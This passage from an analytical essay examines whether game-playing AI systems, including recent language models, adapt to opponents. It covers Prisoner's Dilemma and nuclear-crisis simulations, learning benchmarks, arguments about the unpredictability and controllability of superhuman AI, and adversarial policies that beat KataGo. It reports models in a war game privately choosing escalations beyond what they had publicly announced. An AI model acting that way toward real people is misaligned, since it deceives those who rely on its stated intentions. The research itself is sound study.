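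They looked closely at the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When GPT-4 faced a scripted player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, it never cooperated again. The opponent's defection changed how GPT-4 played, though in a crude way. GPT-4 may have been punishing the defection or exploiting the cooperation that followed, since defecting is the best response to a player who will cooperate whatever happens. GPT-4 also defected throughout when the researchers told it the other player's pattern in advance. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in the third round. The opponent played the same way in both cases, so the change in the prompt caused the difference.

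The clearest evidence came from a coordination game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often settle this by taking turns, but GPT-4 did not take turns with a scripted player that alternated between the options. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the other player's choices but still choose without using those predictions. It coordinated better when they asked it to state a prediction before choosing.

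Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer ones in a much richer game, a simulated nuclear crisis between two states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender (scored −95) to strategic nuclear war (scored 1,000), though the models saw only verbal descriptions, not the scores.

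The forecasts were often good. In games without a deadline, Claude's missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne judges that the models' written assessments also largely matched how each opponent behaved. He describes these assessments as unprompted, but his set-up required every model to assess its opponent each turn, so only their accuracy is informative.

The models often described things accurately without changing how they played. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents had this record in their memory but, according to Payne, did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, although it diagnosed its own problem fairly precisely.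 In one assessment, it wrote that it could judge its uncertainty but had "not translated that into improved predictive performance".

GPT-5.2 changed its play dramatically in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games against the other models. The opponents were the same two models, so the change must have come mainly from the situation. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario. The change also defeated opponents that had judged GPT-5.2 correctly until then. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

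Some of these models may have adapted to their opponents. Payne argues that opponents learned they could safely escalate against GPT-5.2 because it kept showing restraint. That may be right, but Claude may play aggressively against everybody. Its highest actions were about as extreme with a deadline as without one, and it reached nuclear use by the fourth turn against a copy of itself. Each pairing played six games or fewer in each kind of scenario, which is too few to settle whether the models adapted.

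Other work that Payne cites gives mixed evidence on whether language models adapt to their opponents. In Payne's 2025 study with Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even among hostile opponents, which was disastrous for them. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

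### Learning over a series of games

An agent that fails to adapt during one game might still improve over many. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that some game-playing agents improve by updating their parameters, while others change the software around the model, such as its planning routines or stored memories. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that carry lessons from earlier games into later ones: CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank. They compared the agents with 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, who played a total of 709 games.

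Each of the three games has an obvious but poor move that tempts beginners. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them without good moves later. The other two games are Four in a Row and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it escapes. The researchers scored each move with a solver, a search program or a measure of the cat's escape routes, rather than relying on wins.

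People improved quickly by this standard. All 12 Four in a Row players chose the solver's preferred column more often in their last three games than in their first three. All nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's route to the edge. In Othello, ten of 11 players made better choices in critical positions. Only seven of 11 got better at keeping more moves open than their opponent, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. These gains rarely led to more wins. Between the first ten games and the last ten, the median player's win rate rose from zero to 10% in Four in a Row and did not change in the other two games.

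The agents sometimes improved over a short run of games and then lost the gain. ReasoningBank lost two consecutive games of Othello, 12–24 and 11–25. It ran out of legal moves in both, although its notes covered mobility and it had correctly identified the danger during the second game. In its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, CEL dropped a piece for what it described as an immediate win, but it had miscalculated the position and went on to lose. Such errors help explain why the agents did not play steadily better as they collected more sensible advice.

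Guo and colleagues do not name the language models behind the four agents, so it is hard to tell whether the weakness comes from the models or from how the agents store experience. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) help to separate the two in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules, so that models could not rely on what they learned in training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. They tested 11 models over five or ten attempts per game, without changing the models' parameters, and gave the same games to college students. The table shows some of the results on their normalised scale. All the models in it ran in OpenCode, a harness (software that runs a model and gives it tools and records).

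| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best human records in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

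The human figures overstate how well people in general play, because the table includes only the best of the 21 to 30 people who played each game. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the top human records. People had the highest peak, which Li and colleagues attribute to a greater willingness to try something new. After a disappointing attempt, the three best human players set a personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

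How the agents stored experience made a large difference. When the researchers erased the record between attempts, the model Kimi K3 gained only 0.3 points from early to late attempts, compared with 16.9 when its prompt included the full record of earlier attempts. With EvoTest and ReasoningBank, two of the methods that Guo's group had tested, it gained only 1.8 and 8.3. These methods condense experience into instructions or lessons, so a hasty conclusion can mislead every later attempt. In one run, a single failed recipe led EvoTest to rule out many others, including one that would have worked. The differences were smaller for Claude Opus 5, which gained 11.4 with the full record, 9.4 with EvoTest and 12.3 with ReasoningBank. But it gained 21.3 in OpenCode, where it could choose when to look back at earlier results. Much of the patchy learning in the earlier study was therefore probably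 due to how those agents handled their memories.

### The dispute over unfamiliar games

These results also bear on a broader claim by Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues. They argued in 2026 that when a language model plays a game that is new to it, "the result is almost certain failure", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They say this is because commercial games rely on common sense that people acquire by living in the world. They propose a test in which one system would have to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without prior training on them, in about the time a person needs.

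The claim soon stopped being true of every unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover during play, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, which again shows how much scores depend on the software around the model.

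Togelius's group can fairly reply that small puzzle environments are very different from a hundred commercial games, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Learn2Play Bench tests what they proposed. But ARC-AGI-3 also has no opponent, which matters more for the question of adaptation. Its rules stay fixed while the player works them out, whereas an opponent can notice what the player has learned and change how it plays.

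Learn2Play Bench comes slightly closer, because some of its games contain characters whose tastes the player must discover, such as a king who accepts or rejects dishes. In one game, Claude Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash started from scratch with each new boss. Li and colleagues ran some games in two versions, one where the situation stayed the same and one where it changed with each attempt. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the first version and 2.2 in the second, while Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Opus 5, the stronger model, was better at applying a general rule to a new character, which is part of adapting to a new opponent. But these characters follow fixed rules and don't learn about the player.

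### Evidence of adaptation to a particular opponent

People change their play in response to an opponent, which is part of what makes them steerable. In the trust task, they generally handed over more money after a generous repayment, and the profit-seeking adversary relied on this habit. Dezfouli's experiments show that a system can exploit such habits in short, simple tasks with small stakes, but they don't show that it could do the same to a practised player who expects to be manipulated.

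It is well established that a narrow AI system can use a person's choices as they happen to decide its next move, but it is less clear how much this helps. The article by Dezfouli and colleagues reports no version of the choice or trust task in which the adversary could not see the person's choices, so some of the effect may have come from tactics that work on almost everybody. Ataraxos beat a Stratego champion without adapting to him, which shows that a well-trained general strategy can be enough to beat an expert.

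The evidence for general-purpose models is weaker. GPT-4 retaliated after a defection but did not coordinate with a partner who took turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash described their opponents well but often failed to act on those descriptions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 learned hidden rules from experience, but the experiment did not test them against an adapting opponent.

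Erasing the record between attempts, as Li's group did with Kimi K3, would also be a good way to test adaptation to an opponent. A stronger test would swap the record for a different player's. In matching pennies, a model that adapts and has the true record of an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time should earn up to 0.2 a round. If it instead has the record of a player who shows heads 40% of the time, it should bet on tails and lose up to 0.2 a round until new results correct it. A model that describes its opponents well but doesn't act on those descriptions would earn about the same with either record.

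## Why is an adapting player harder to predict than a fixed one?

To predict an adaptive player's next move, an observer needs to know what happened earlier in the match as well as the current position. If the opponent also adapts, each player's changes influence the other's, which makes both harder to predict. A player can also be hard to predict because it chooses at random or is better at the game than the observer, but this is just as true of fixed players.

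### More histories than anyone can test

Each round of rock-paper-scissors can go nine ways, because each player has three moves. The first nine rounds can therefore go 9^9, or 387,420,489, different ways, and an adaptive player could in principle respond differently to each of them in round ten. A player that ignores the past chooses its moves with the same odds every round, so a tester who watches it for 1,000 rounds, against any opponent, can typically estimate the odds of each move to within 1.5 percentage points.

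A computer that tried 1,000 histories a second would get through all 387 million in about four and a half days. But by round 20 there are about 1.4 × 10^18 histories, and the same computer would need 43 million years. If the player also chooses at random, the tester has to try each history more than once to estimate the odds of each move.

A tester has fewer histories to cover if the player never chooses at random, because the player's moves then follow from its opponent's. The tester only has to vary the opponent's moves, which leaves 3^9, or 19,683, histories before round 10 and about 1.2 billion before round 20. But the computer would still need more than 2,000 years to cover every history before round 30.

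These counts assume that the tester can't see inside the player. Someone who knows how it works may need far fewer tests, because many different histories can leave it in the same internal state. Shannon's mind-reading machine stored two bits for each of eight situations, so its memory had only 2^16, or 65,536, possible settings however long the game lasted. An engineer could list what it would do in each of them. For most neural networks, such a list would be impossibly long. The predicting network that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people's choices kept at most ten numbers in memory, but if each number takes up 32 bits, that memory has about 10^96 possible settings.

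A frozen policy with a memory has the same problem, but a tester can clear the memory and start every test from the same point. If a system keeps parameter changes from earlier matches, its history includes those matches too, and past test results may no longer apply.

Some forecasts hold for every history of play without any testing. A rock-paper-scissors program that can only output rock, paper or scissors will always play one of them, and it will lose at most one point in the next round. Tests on a sample of histories can also support statistical claims about untested ones, within limits.

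### Random moves with known odds

In matching pennies, a player has a good reason to make its moves unpredictable. If the opponent guesses the matcher's next coin correctly with probability f and shows the other side, it earns an average of f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1, per round. At 60% accuracy, that is 0.2 per round. So if supervisors could forecast the matcher's moves from the public record of play, any opponent who used the same record would beat it.

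The matcher can announce that it is tossing a fair coin without giving the opponent any advantage, and an observer can then estimate its results over many rounds. Over 100 rounds, the coin has about a 96% chance of showing between 40 and 60 heads. Whatever the opponent does, the matcher's average result typically differs from zero by only about 1/√n after n rounds, which is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

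The safe odds are not always even. Suppose the matcher wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the other payoffs stay the same. Its equilibrium strategy is then to show heads only 40% of the time, which wins an average of 0.2 a round against any opponent. An observer who always guesses tails will be right 60% of the time, but the opponent can't profit from that guess. If it shows heads to avoid a match, it loses an average of 0.2 a round, because 60% of the time it wins 1 and 40% of the time it loses 2. So a good player can let its opponent predict the equilibrium odds, as long as the opponent can't predict any departure from them.

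Fixed players also randomise their moves, as Ataraxos did at Stratego. Adapting can make a player less random, because a best response never requires random choice. An engineer who can read its model of the opponent may then know the player's next move.

An operator can also know more about the randomness than the opponent does. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the rest of the program is deterministic, an operator who stores the seed and the opponent's moves can replay the match exactly to help find out why the system did something.

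### Moves that only a stronger player would find

A chess program can surprise everybody without choosing at random, by finding moves that its observers overlook. The term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, describes what an observer can and cannot predict about a more intelligent system. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, the observer becomes less confident about the system's exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. The article gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had made it better at chess than themselves, but still knew that it would try to win.

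In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's chess from an ordinary grandmaster's, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in a given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player helps him predict who will win, but not which moves Kasparov will make.

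A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later forum discussion of the essay, objected that a coin also fits this description. Nobody can predict each toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads, and the coin isn't intelligent. The commenter is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable total are not evidence of skill. But swapping Kasparov's moves for equally surprising random ones would lose him the game, whereas swapping one fair coin for another leaves the expected total unchanged. A stronger player might also predict many of Kasparov's moves, while no observer can predict a fair coin, so how unpredictable a skilled player is depends on the observer.

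Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no such person can exist.

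The argument depends on the claim that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be equally smart. This claim is fairly convincing within a single game, because someone who could foresee a champion's move in every position, in the time the champion takes, could play those moves and do equally well.

Yampolskiy's proof is less convincing if the forecaster has more time or better information. A person who needs a week to work out a champion's move can't play like a champion, but could still check a system's decisions in advance. A person with a copy of a deterministic program can run it from the same position and see its move without getting better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is then doing the predicting. That may be enough to defend the proof, but an operator can still use the copy to find out what the system is about to do.

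The proof also rules out only consistent prediction, so a forecaster could still predict 95% of moves correctly. If the errors are independent, that forecaster would predict every move of a 40-move game about 13% of the time. Even 95% accuracy may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the moves a weaker player fails to predict may well be the ones that decide the game.

Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the system. He also quotes a passage suggesting that a system can be unpredictable even if it is less capable than people overall, provided it searches among options that people find hard to consider. A surprising move is therefore only weak evidence that the system is smarter than its observers.

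A player can be hard to predict without adapting. Yampolskiy's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the board-game program AlphaZero, whose developers didn't know which decisions their systems would make from turn to turn. Designers have the same problem with a frozen policy that plays better than they do. But freezing a policy can make it predictable if the game is simple enough. Yampolskiy grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that engineers can verify a static noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it fully.

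An observer can predict a skilled system's results only as well as they know its goal and its opposition. Sony's engineers could expect Ace to try to win at table tennis, but they could not tell from that whether it would beat professionals. Observers can be more certain about a system's limits. However strong a chess program becomes, software that enforces the rules will stop it from moving a bishop like a rook. In his survey of the debate, Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks the laws of physics let people rule out some possibilities for a future with dominant AI.

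### Two players who try to predict each other

An adapting player is even harder for an opponent to predict, because acting on a forecast can make it wrong. In matching pennies, if the matcher expects tails and shows tails, the other player will show heads if they foresee this. Foster and Young (2001) prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games this problem persists however the players learn.

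In one version of matching pennies, the players buy each other treats, such as ice cream and milk shakes, and neither knows how much the other values each treat. A player that always makes its best move will choose one side for certain unless the two sides look exactly equally good. An opponent who predicts this well will do the same. One of the two choices must then be a mistake, because one player wins when the sides match and the other wins when they differ. Both players can therefore predict each other correctly only if at least one of them chooses at random, which a strictly rational player does only when it is exactly indifferent.

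Exact indifference is very unlikely. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.03 to the matcher and everything else is worth 1 or −1 as before. The matcher is then indifferent only if it expects heads with probability 2/4.03, or about 49.63%. A matcher that forecasts by counting would need to see heads in exactly 200 of 403 rounds, or a multiple such as 400 of 806. If the value of the prize is instead a random real number, then with probability one no count will ever make the matcher exactly indifferent. The same applies to other ways of forecasting, because at any point in the game there are only finitely many possible histories, and so only finitely many possible forecasts.

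This simple argument covers players who care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, as long as they value later rounds less than earlier ones. It applies to two-player games whose payoffs differ by small random amounts from those of a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the moves. These amounts are drawn once, before play begins, and each player knows only its own payoffs. Both players base their forecasts only on the moves they observe and choose the best strategy given those forecasts. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to an equilibrium.

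"Predict" here means forecasting the odds of the opponent's next move, so this result is stronger than saying that nobody can call a coin toss. How often the forecasts fail is less clear. According to a preprint, they fail in almost every round, but in the published abstract Foster and Young claim only that forecasts are substantially wrong some positive fraction of the time.

Foster and Young recount an earlier, more optimistic theorem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. For example, if each player believes the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, each will almost always see one side as better and choose it with certainty. Neither is then tossing a coin, so both players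 initially gave no probability to the other's real strategy.

The theorem limits what the players can predict more than what an observer can. If each player counts the other's past moves and plays the best response to those counts, the long-run share of heads in ordinary matching pennies approaches one half. An observer can forecast that share even while the players keep mispredicting the next round. The difficulty also disappears in the ordinary game if the players know each other's payoffs, because both can then work out the equilibrium and play it.

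A player that tosses a fair coin regardless of what its opponent does also breaks the feedback loop, because the opponent can learn its odds. Freezing a system's parameters does not necessarily break the loop. In the theorem, a strategy is a rule that gives the odds of each move after every possible history, and a frozen policy with a memory is such a rule.

### Small differences that grow

Many learning programs don't switch entirely to the move that looks best. They change their odds gradually, which puts them outside Foster and Young's theorem, but their behaviour can still be hard to forecast. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two such players at rock-paper-scissors. Each player's odds followed the equation

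dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay].

Here xᵢ is the player's probability of choosing move i, (Ay)ᵢ is what the player earns on average from that move against the opponent's current probabilities, and x·Ay is what the player earns on average overall. The player becomes more likely to choose moves that earn more than this overall average and less likely to choose those that earn less.

In the standard game, where a tie is worth nothing, the players' odds moved in regular patterns. When the researchers gave one player a small gain from each tie and the other an equal loss, the learning became chaotic from some starting points, meaning that tiny differences in the starting odds grew exponentially. This happened from three of the five starting points with reported growth rates when a tie was worth 0.25, and from four of the five when it was worth 0.5.

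At 0.25, the fastest growth rate was about 0.049 per unit of time, so a small difference in the starting odds doubled roughly every 14 units. An observer who measured those odds ten times more precisely could forecast only about 47 units further ahead. Starting points that lead to regular behaviour also lie very close to ones that lead to chaotic behaviour, so the observer can't tell in advance which will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

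The equation contains no randomness, so anyone who knew the starting odds exactly could calculate the rest. The average payoff is also predictable. In the long run it equals the equilibrium payoff on every path, although the payoff at any given moment can stray further from it than under equilibrium play. When the two players' tie payoffs added up to more than zero, the players in the simulation mostly used one move for a while, then switched to the next in the predictable order rock, paper, scissors, but the time they spent on each move varied irregularly.

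These simulations use an idealised form of learning with infinitely small steps, in which each player responds to the other's true odds. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove a related result for players who learn in separate rounds using multiplicative weights, a common learning rule. Each player keeps a score for each move and, after every round, adds what that move would have earned on average against the opponent's odds. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(ε × score), where ε is the step size.

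Suppose both players use this rule in matching pennies with a step size of 0.1. One starts with a 51% chance of heads and the other with 50%. The matcher moves towards the side the opponent favours, the opponent moves away from the side the matcher favours, and their odds swing back and forth about every 63 rounds. Each swing is slightly larger than the last, so within 500 rounds the chance of heads ranges from about 40% to 60%. If a second match starts from slightly different odds, the gap between the two matches' odds doubles about every 140 rounds, as long as the odds stay fairly close to even.

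The general theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each player has a best move whatever the other does. Both players must use multiplicative weights with a small enough step size (at most 1/512 when each has two moves). The exponential growth holds only while no move's probability falls below some minimum. Cheung and Piliouras also extend the result to a family of similar learning rules and to step sizes that shrink slowly over time.

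With such small steps, the chaos can take a long time to matter. In matching pennies with a step size of 1/512, a small gap takes about 360,000 rounds to double, which is too slow to notice in an ordinary match. From many starting points, the players also drift towards choosing one move nearly all the time. An observer can then guess most of their moves correctly, but will find it hard to forecast when they will switch.

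Results are again easier to forecast than moves. Multiplicative weights is a *no-regret* rule: with suitable step sizes, it earns nearly as much per round over a long game as the best single move would have. In matching pennies, always showing heads and always showing tails earn opposite amounts against any series of coins, so the better of the two never ends below zero. The learner's average therefore can't end far below zero whatever the opponent does, and designers can use such guarantees to certify a limit on losses.

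Designers can also choose a different learning rule. Cheung and Piliouras cite modified rules that settle into an equilibrium in some zero-sum games. They don't claim that people learn by multiplicative weights, so we can learn little from their theorem about a match between a program and a person.

### Learning that can imitate a computer

In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) go further, proving that two players in a certain game form a Turing complete system just by adjusting their odds according to the equation Sato's group used. A Turing complete system can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

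The proof starts from a set of equations that other mathematicians built while studying fluid dynamics, and which can simulate any computer program. Andrade and colleagues translate these equations into the payoffs of a game, so that the players' starting odds represent a program and its input. The program stops with a particular output if and only if the players' odds eventually enter a particular region.

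No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. It follows that no general method can determine whether the odds in this game will ever enter a given region. The question of whether two learners will ever get close to an equilibrium has the same form, so no general method can answer it either.

The game in the proof is very unlike the ones people play. Andrade and colleagues' size bound allows up to about 10^17 moves per player, though they think a smaller game would probably work. The two players have the same payoffs and starting odds, so they change in step and are not opponents in a zero-sum game. The proof also needs continuous time and exact odds. For learning in separate rounds, Andrade and colleagues show only that multiplicative weights can imitate a computer for a fixed number of steps, if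 the step size is small enough. Whether it can do so indefinitely is an open question. Andrade and colleagues also stress that a particular game or learning rule may avoid the problem entirely.

The undecidable question is whether something will *ever* happen, but matches end. An engineer can run copies of a learning program and a given opponent program for 1,000 rounds to see whether the learner will show heads more than 95% of the time at some point in those rounds. If the opponent is a person, the engineer doesn't know what moves to feed the copy and again faces too many possible histories to check. A designer can avoid tracing the learning by capping the program's chance of showing heads at 90%, so that it never reaches 95% against any opponent.

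## Can an opponent steer a system that learns from its moves?

An adaptive player bases its next move partly on its opponent's earlier moves, so an opponent who knows roughly how the player learns can choose moves that lead it to particular conclusions. An opponent has no such influence over a matching-pennies player that chooses each move by tossing a fair coin.

### Beating a counting program every round

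Suppose a matcher tallies the opponent's coins and shows whichever side has come up more often, or heads when the tally is level. The opponent, who wins when the coins differ, can predict each choice by keeping the same tally. In the first round the tally is level, so the opponent expects heads and shows tails. Tails then leads by one, so the matcher shows tails and the opponent shows heads. The tally is level again and the cycle repeats. By alternating, the opponent wins every round without looking at the matcher's coins.

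If the matcher instead tosses a coin whenever the tally is level, the opponent breaks even on average in those rounds and wins all the others, for an overall average gain of half a chip a round. A better predictor would detect the alternation. But if that predictor is also deterministic, an opponent who knows its rule and sees the same history can run a copy of it and beat it too.

Game theorists call the counting matcher's method *fictitious play*. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, describe it as easy to predict and exploit. They cite earlier work by De Cote and Jennings on sequences of moves that look like steady odds to a fictitious player but earn more than real steady odds would.

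### Paying to teach a habit

An opponent can also lose on purpose. Suppose it shows heads for 10 rounds at one chip each and loses each time. The next round is worth 50 chips. After seeing 10 heads and no tails, the matcher shows heads again, but the opponent shows tails and finishes 40 chips ahead. The matcher has won 10 of the 11 rounds, so a supervisor who tracked only its win rate would think it was doing well.

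The profit comes from the unequal stakes. If every round were worth one chip, switching to tails would only have won back the chips lost before the switch by the time the tally was level again. In poker, players choose how much to bet, so an opponent can lose small pots and wait for a large one.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't necessarily protect the matcher. If it tosses a fair coin for the first ten rounds and only then starts to use its tally, the opponent loses nothing on average while teaching it, and still wins the fifty chips.

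Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this difficulty in 2007, which researchers call the problem of being taught and exploited. It applies to programs like the one Ganzfried and Sandholm present for games such as poker in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. The program starts from an equilibrium strategy, adjusts its opponent model to the action frequencies it observes, and keeps updating its best response during play. It can exploit an opponent after only a few interactions, but learning that quickly could also make it easier for an opponent to teach it a false lesson. The profit-seeking adversary in Dezfouli's trust task showed that people are vulnerable to the same tactic.

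### What a no-regret learner can lose

No-regret rules limit what an opponent can gain this way. The counting matcher isn't a no-regret rule, because it loses every round to the alternating opponent when always showing heads would have broken even. With a suitable step size, multiplicative weights, the gradual rule from the previous section, has an expected loss of at most about 37 chips over 1,000 one-chip rounds of matching pennies against any opponent, compared with 1,000 for the counting matcher.

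But this limit grows with the largest stake, so it gives little protection against a single high-stakes round. With a step size of 0.1, a matcher using multiplicative weights would show heads with 88% probability after seeing ten heads in a row. The opponent in the fifty-chip example would still gain about 34 chips on average, not much less than the 40 it took from the counting program.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much an opponent can gain in a long match where the possible payoffs stay the same. They compared this gain with the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to the odds of playing each move and letting the other player choose a best response. They proved that an opponent can average nearly this much per round against any no-regret learner, provided that each of the learner's moves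 is sometimes strictly worth playing. The opponent plays odds close to the ones it would have announced, and the learner eventually settles on the best response to them.

In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value is just the value of the game, so in matching pennies the opponent's average gain per round shrinks towards zero. The same ceiling, the Stackelberg value, applies in any game where the learner has only two moves. With three moves, an opponent can sometimes do better. Deng and colleagues show this with a game like the one below, where the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's. (They use a small variable amount where the table has 0.1.)

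| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is zero. But suppose the match lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the move that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. By then Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right nothing and Mid −500, so the learner plays Left and the opponent earns nothing. The opponent then switches to Bottom. After about 50 more rounds, Left's total falls below zero and the learner moves to Right, which earns the opponent 2 a round. Mid is now the learner's best reply, but its total takes the remaining 450 rounds to climb back to zero, so the learner keeps playing Right and the opponent earns about 900 in all.

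The learner finishes with about zero, which is also the most it could have earned by playing the same move all match. It therefore meets the ordinary no-regret standard, but it could have earned 450 more by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right.

This is a mistake under a stricter standard, *no swap regret*. A learner meets this standard if it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one move with another move. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against such a learner. They also note that a known construction can turn any no-regret rule into one that meets the stricter standard.

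The opponent in this example needs to know the learner's payoffs, but not its exact learning rule. Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against any *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays a move whose past total is well behind the best. Multiplicative weights and several other popular rules belong to this class. The opponent can calculate the totals from its own moves, so it doesn't need to observe the learner's moves. But it does have to get the timing right, because if it kept playing Bottom much beyond round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid and the opponent would lose 2 a round.

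Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the most profitable plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) concludes that this problem is computationally intractable. This gives a learner only limited protection, because an opponent can profit from a plan as simple as playing Top and then Bottom without knowing whether a better one exists.

### Attacks on a frozen Go program

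Freezing a system's policy prevents an opponent from teaching it anything, but also preserves any weaknesses it already has. One example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

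In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. They assumed that KataGo's policy was fixed and that an attacker could run its network on any position. The attacking program practised against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had an almost perfect model of its opponent before the match began.

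The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per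 move, where a visit is roughly one position examined. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs, but its method was simple enough for people to copy. One member of the team, a strong player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

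### Repairs to KataGo since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same trick.

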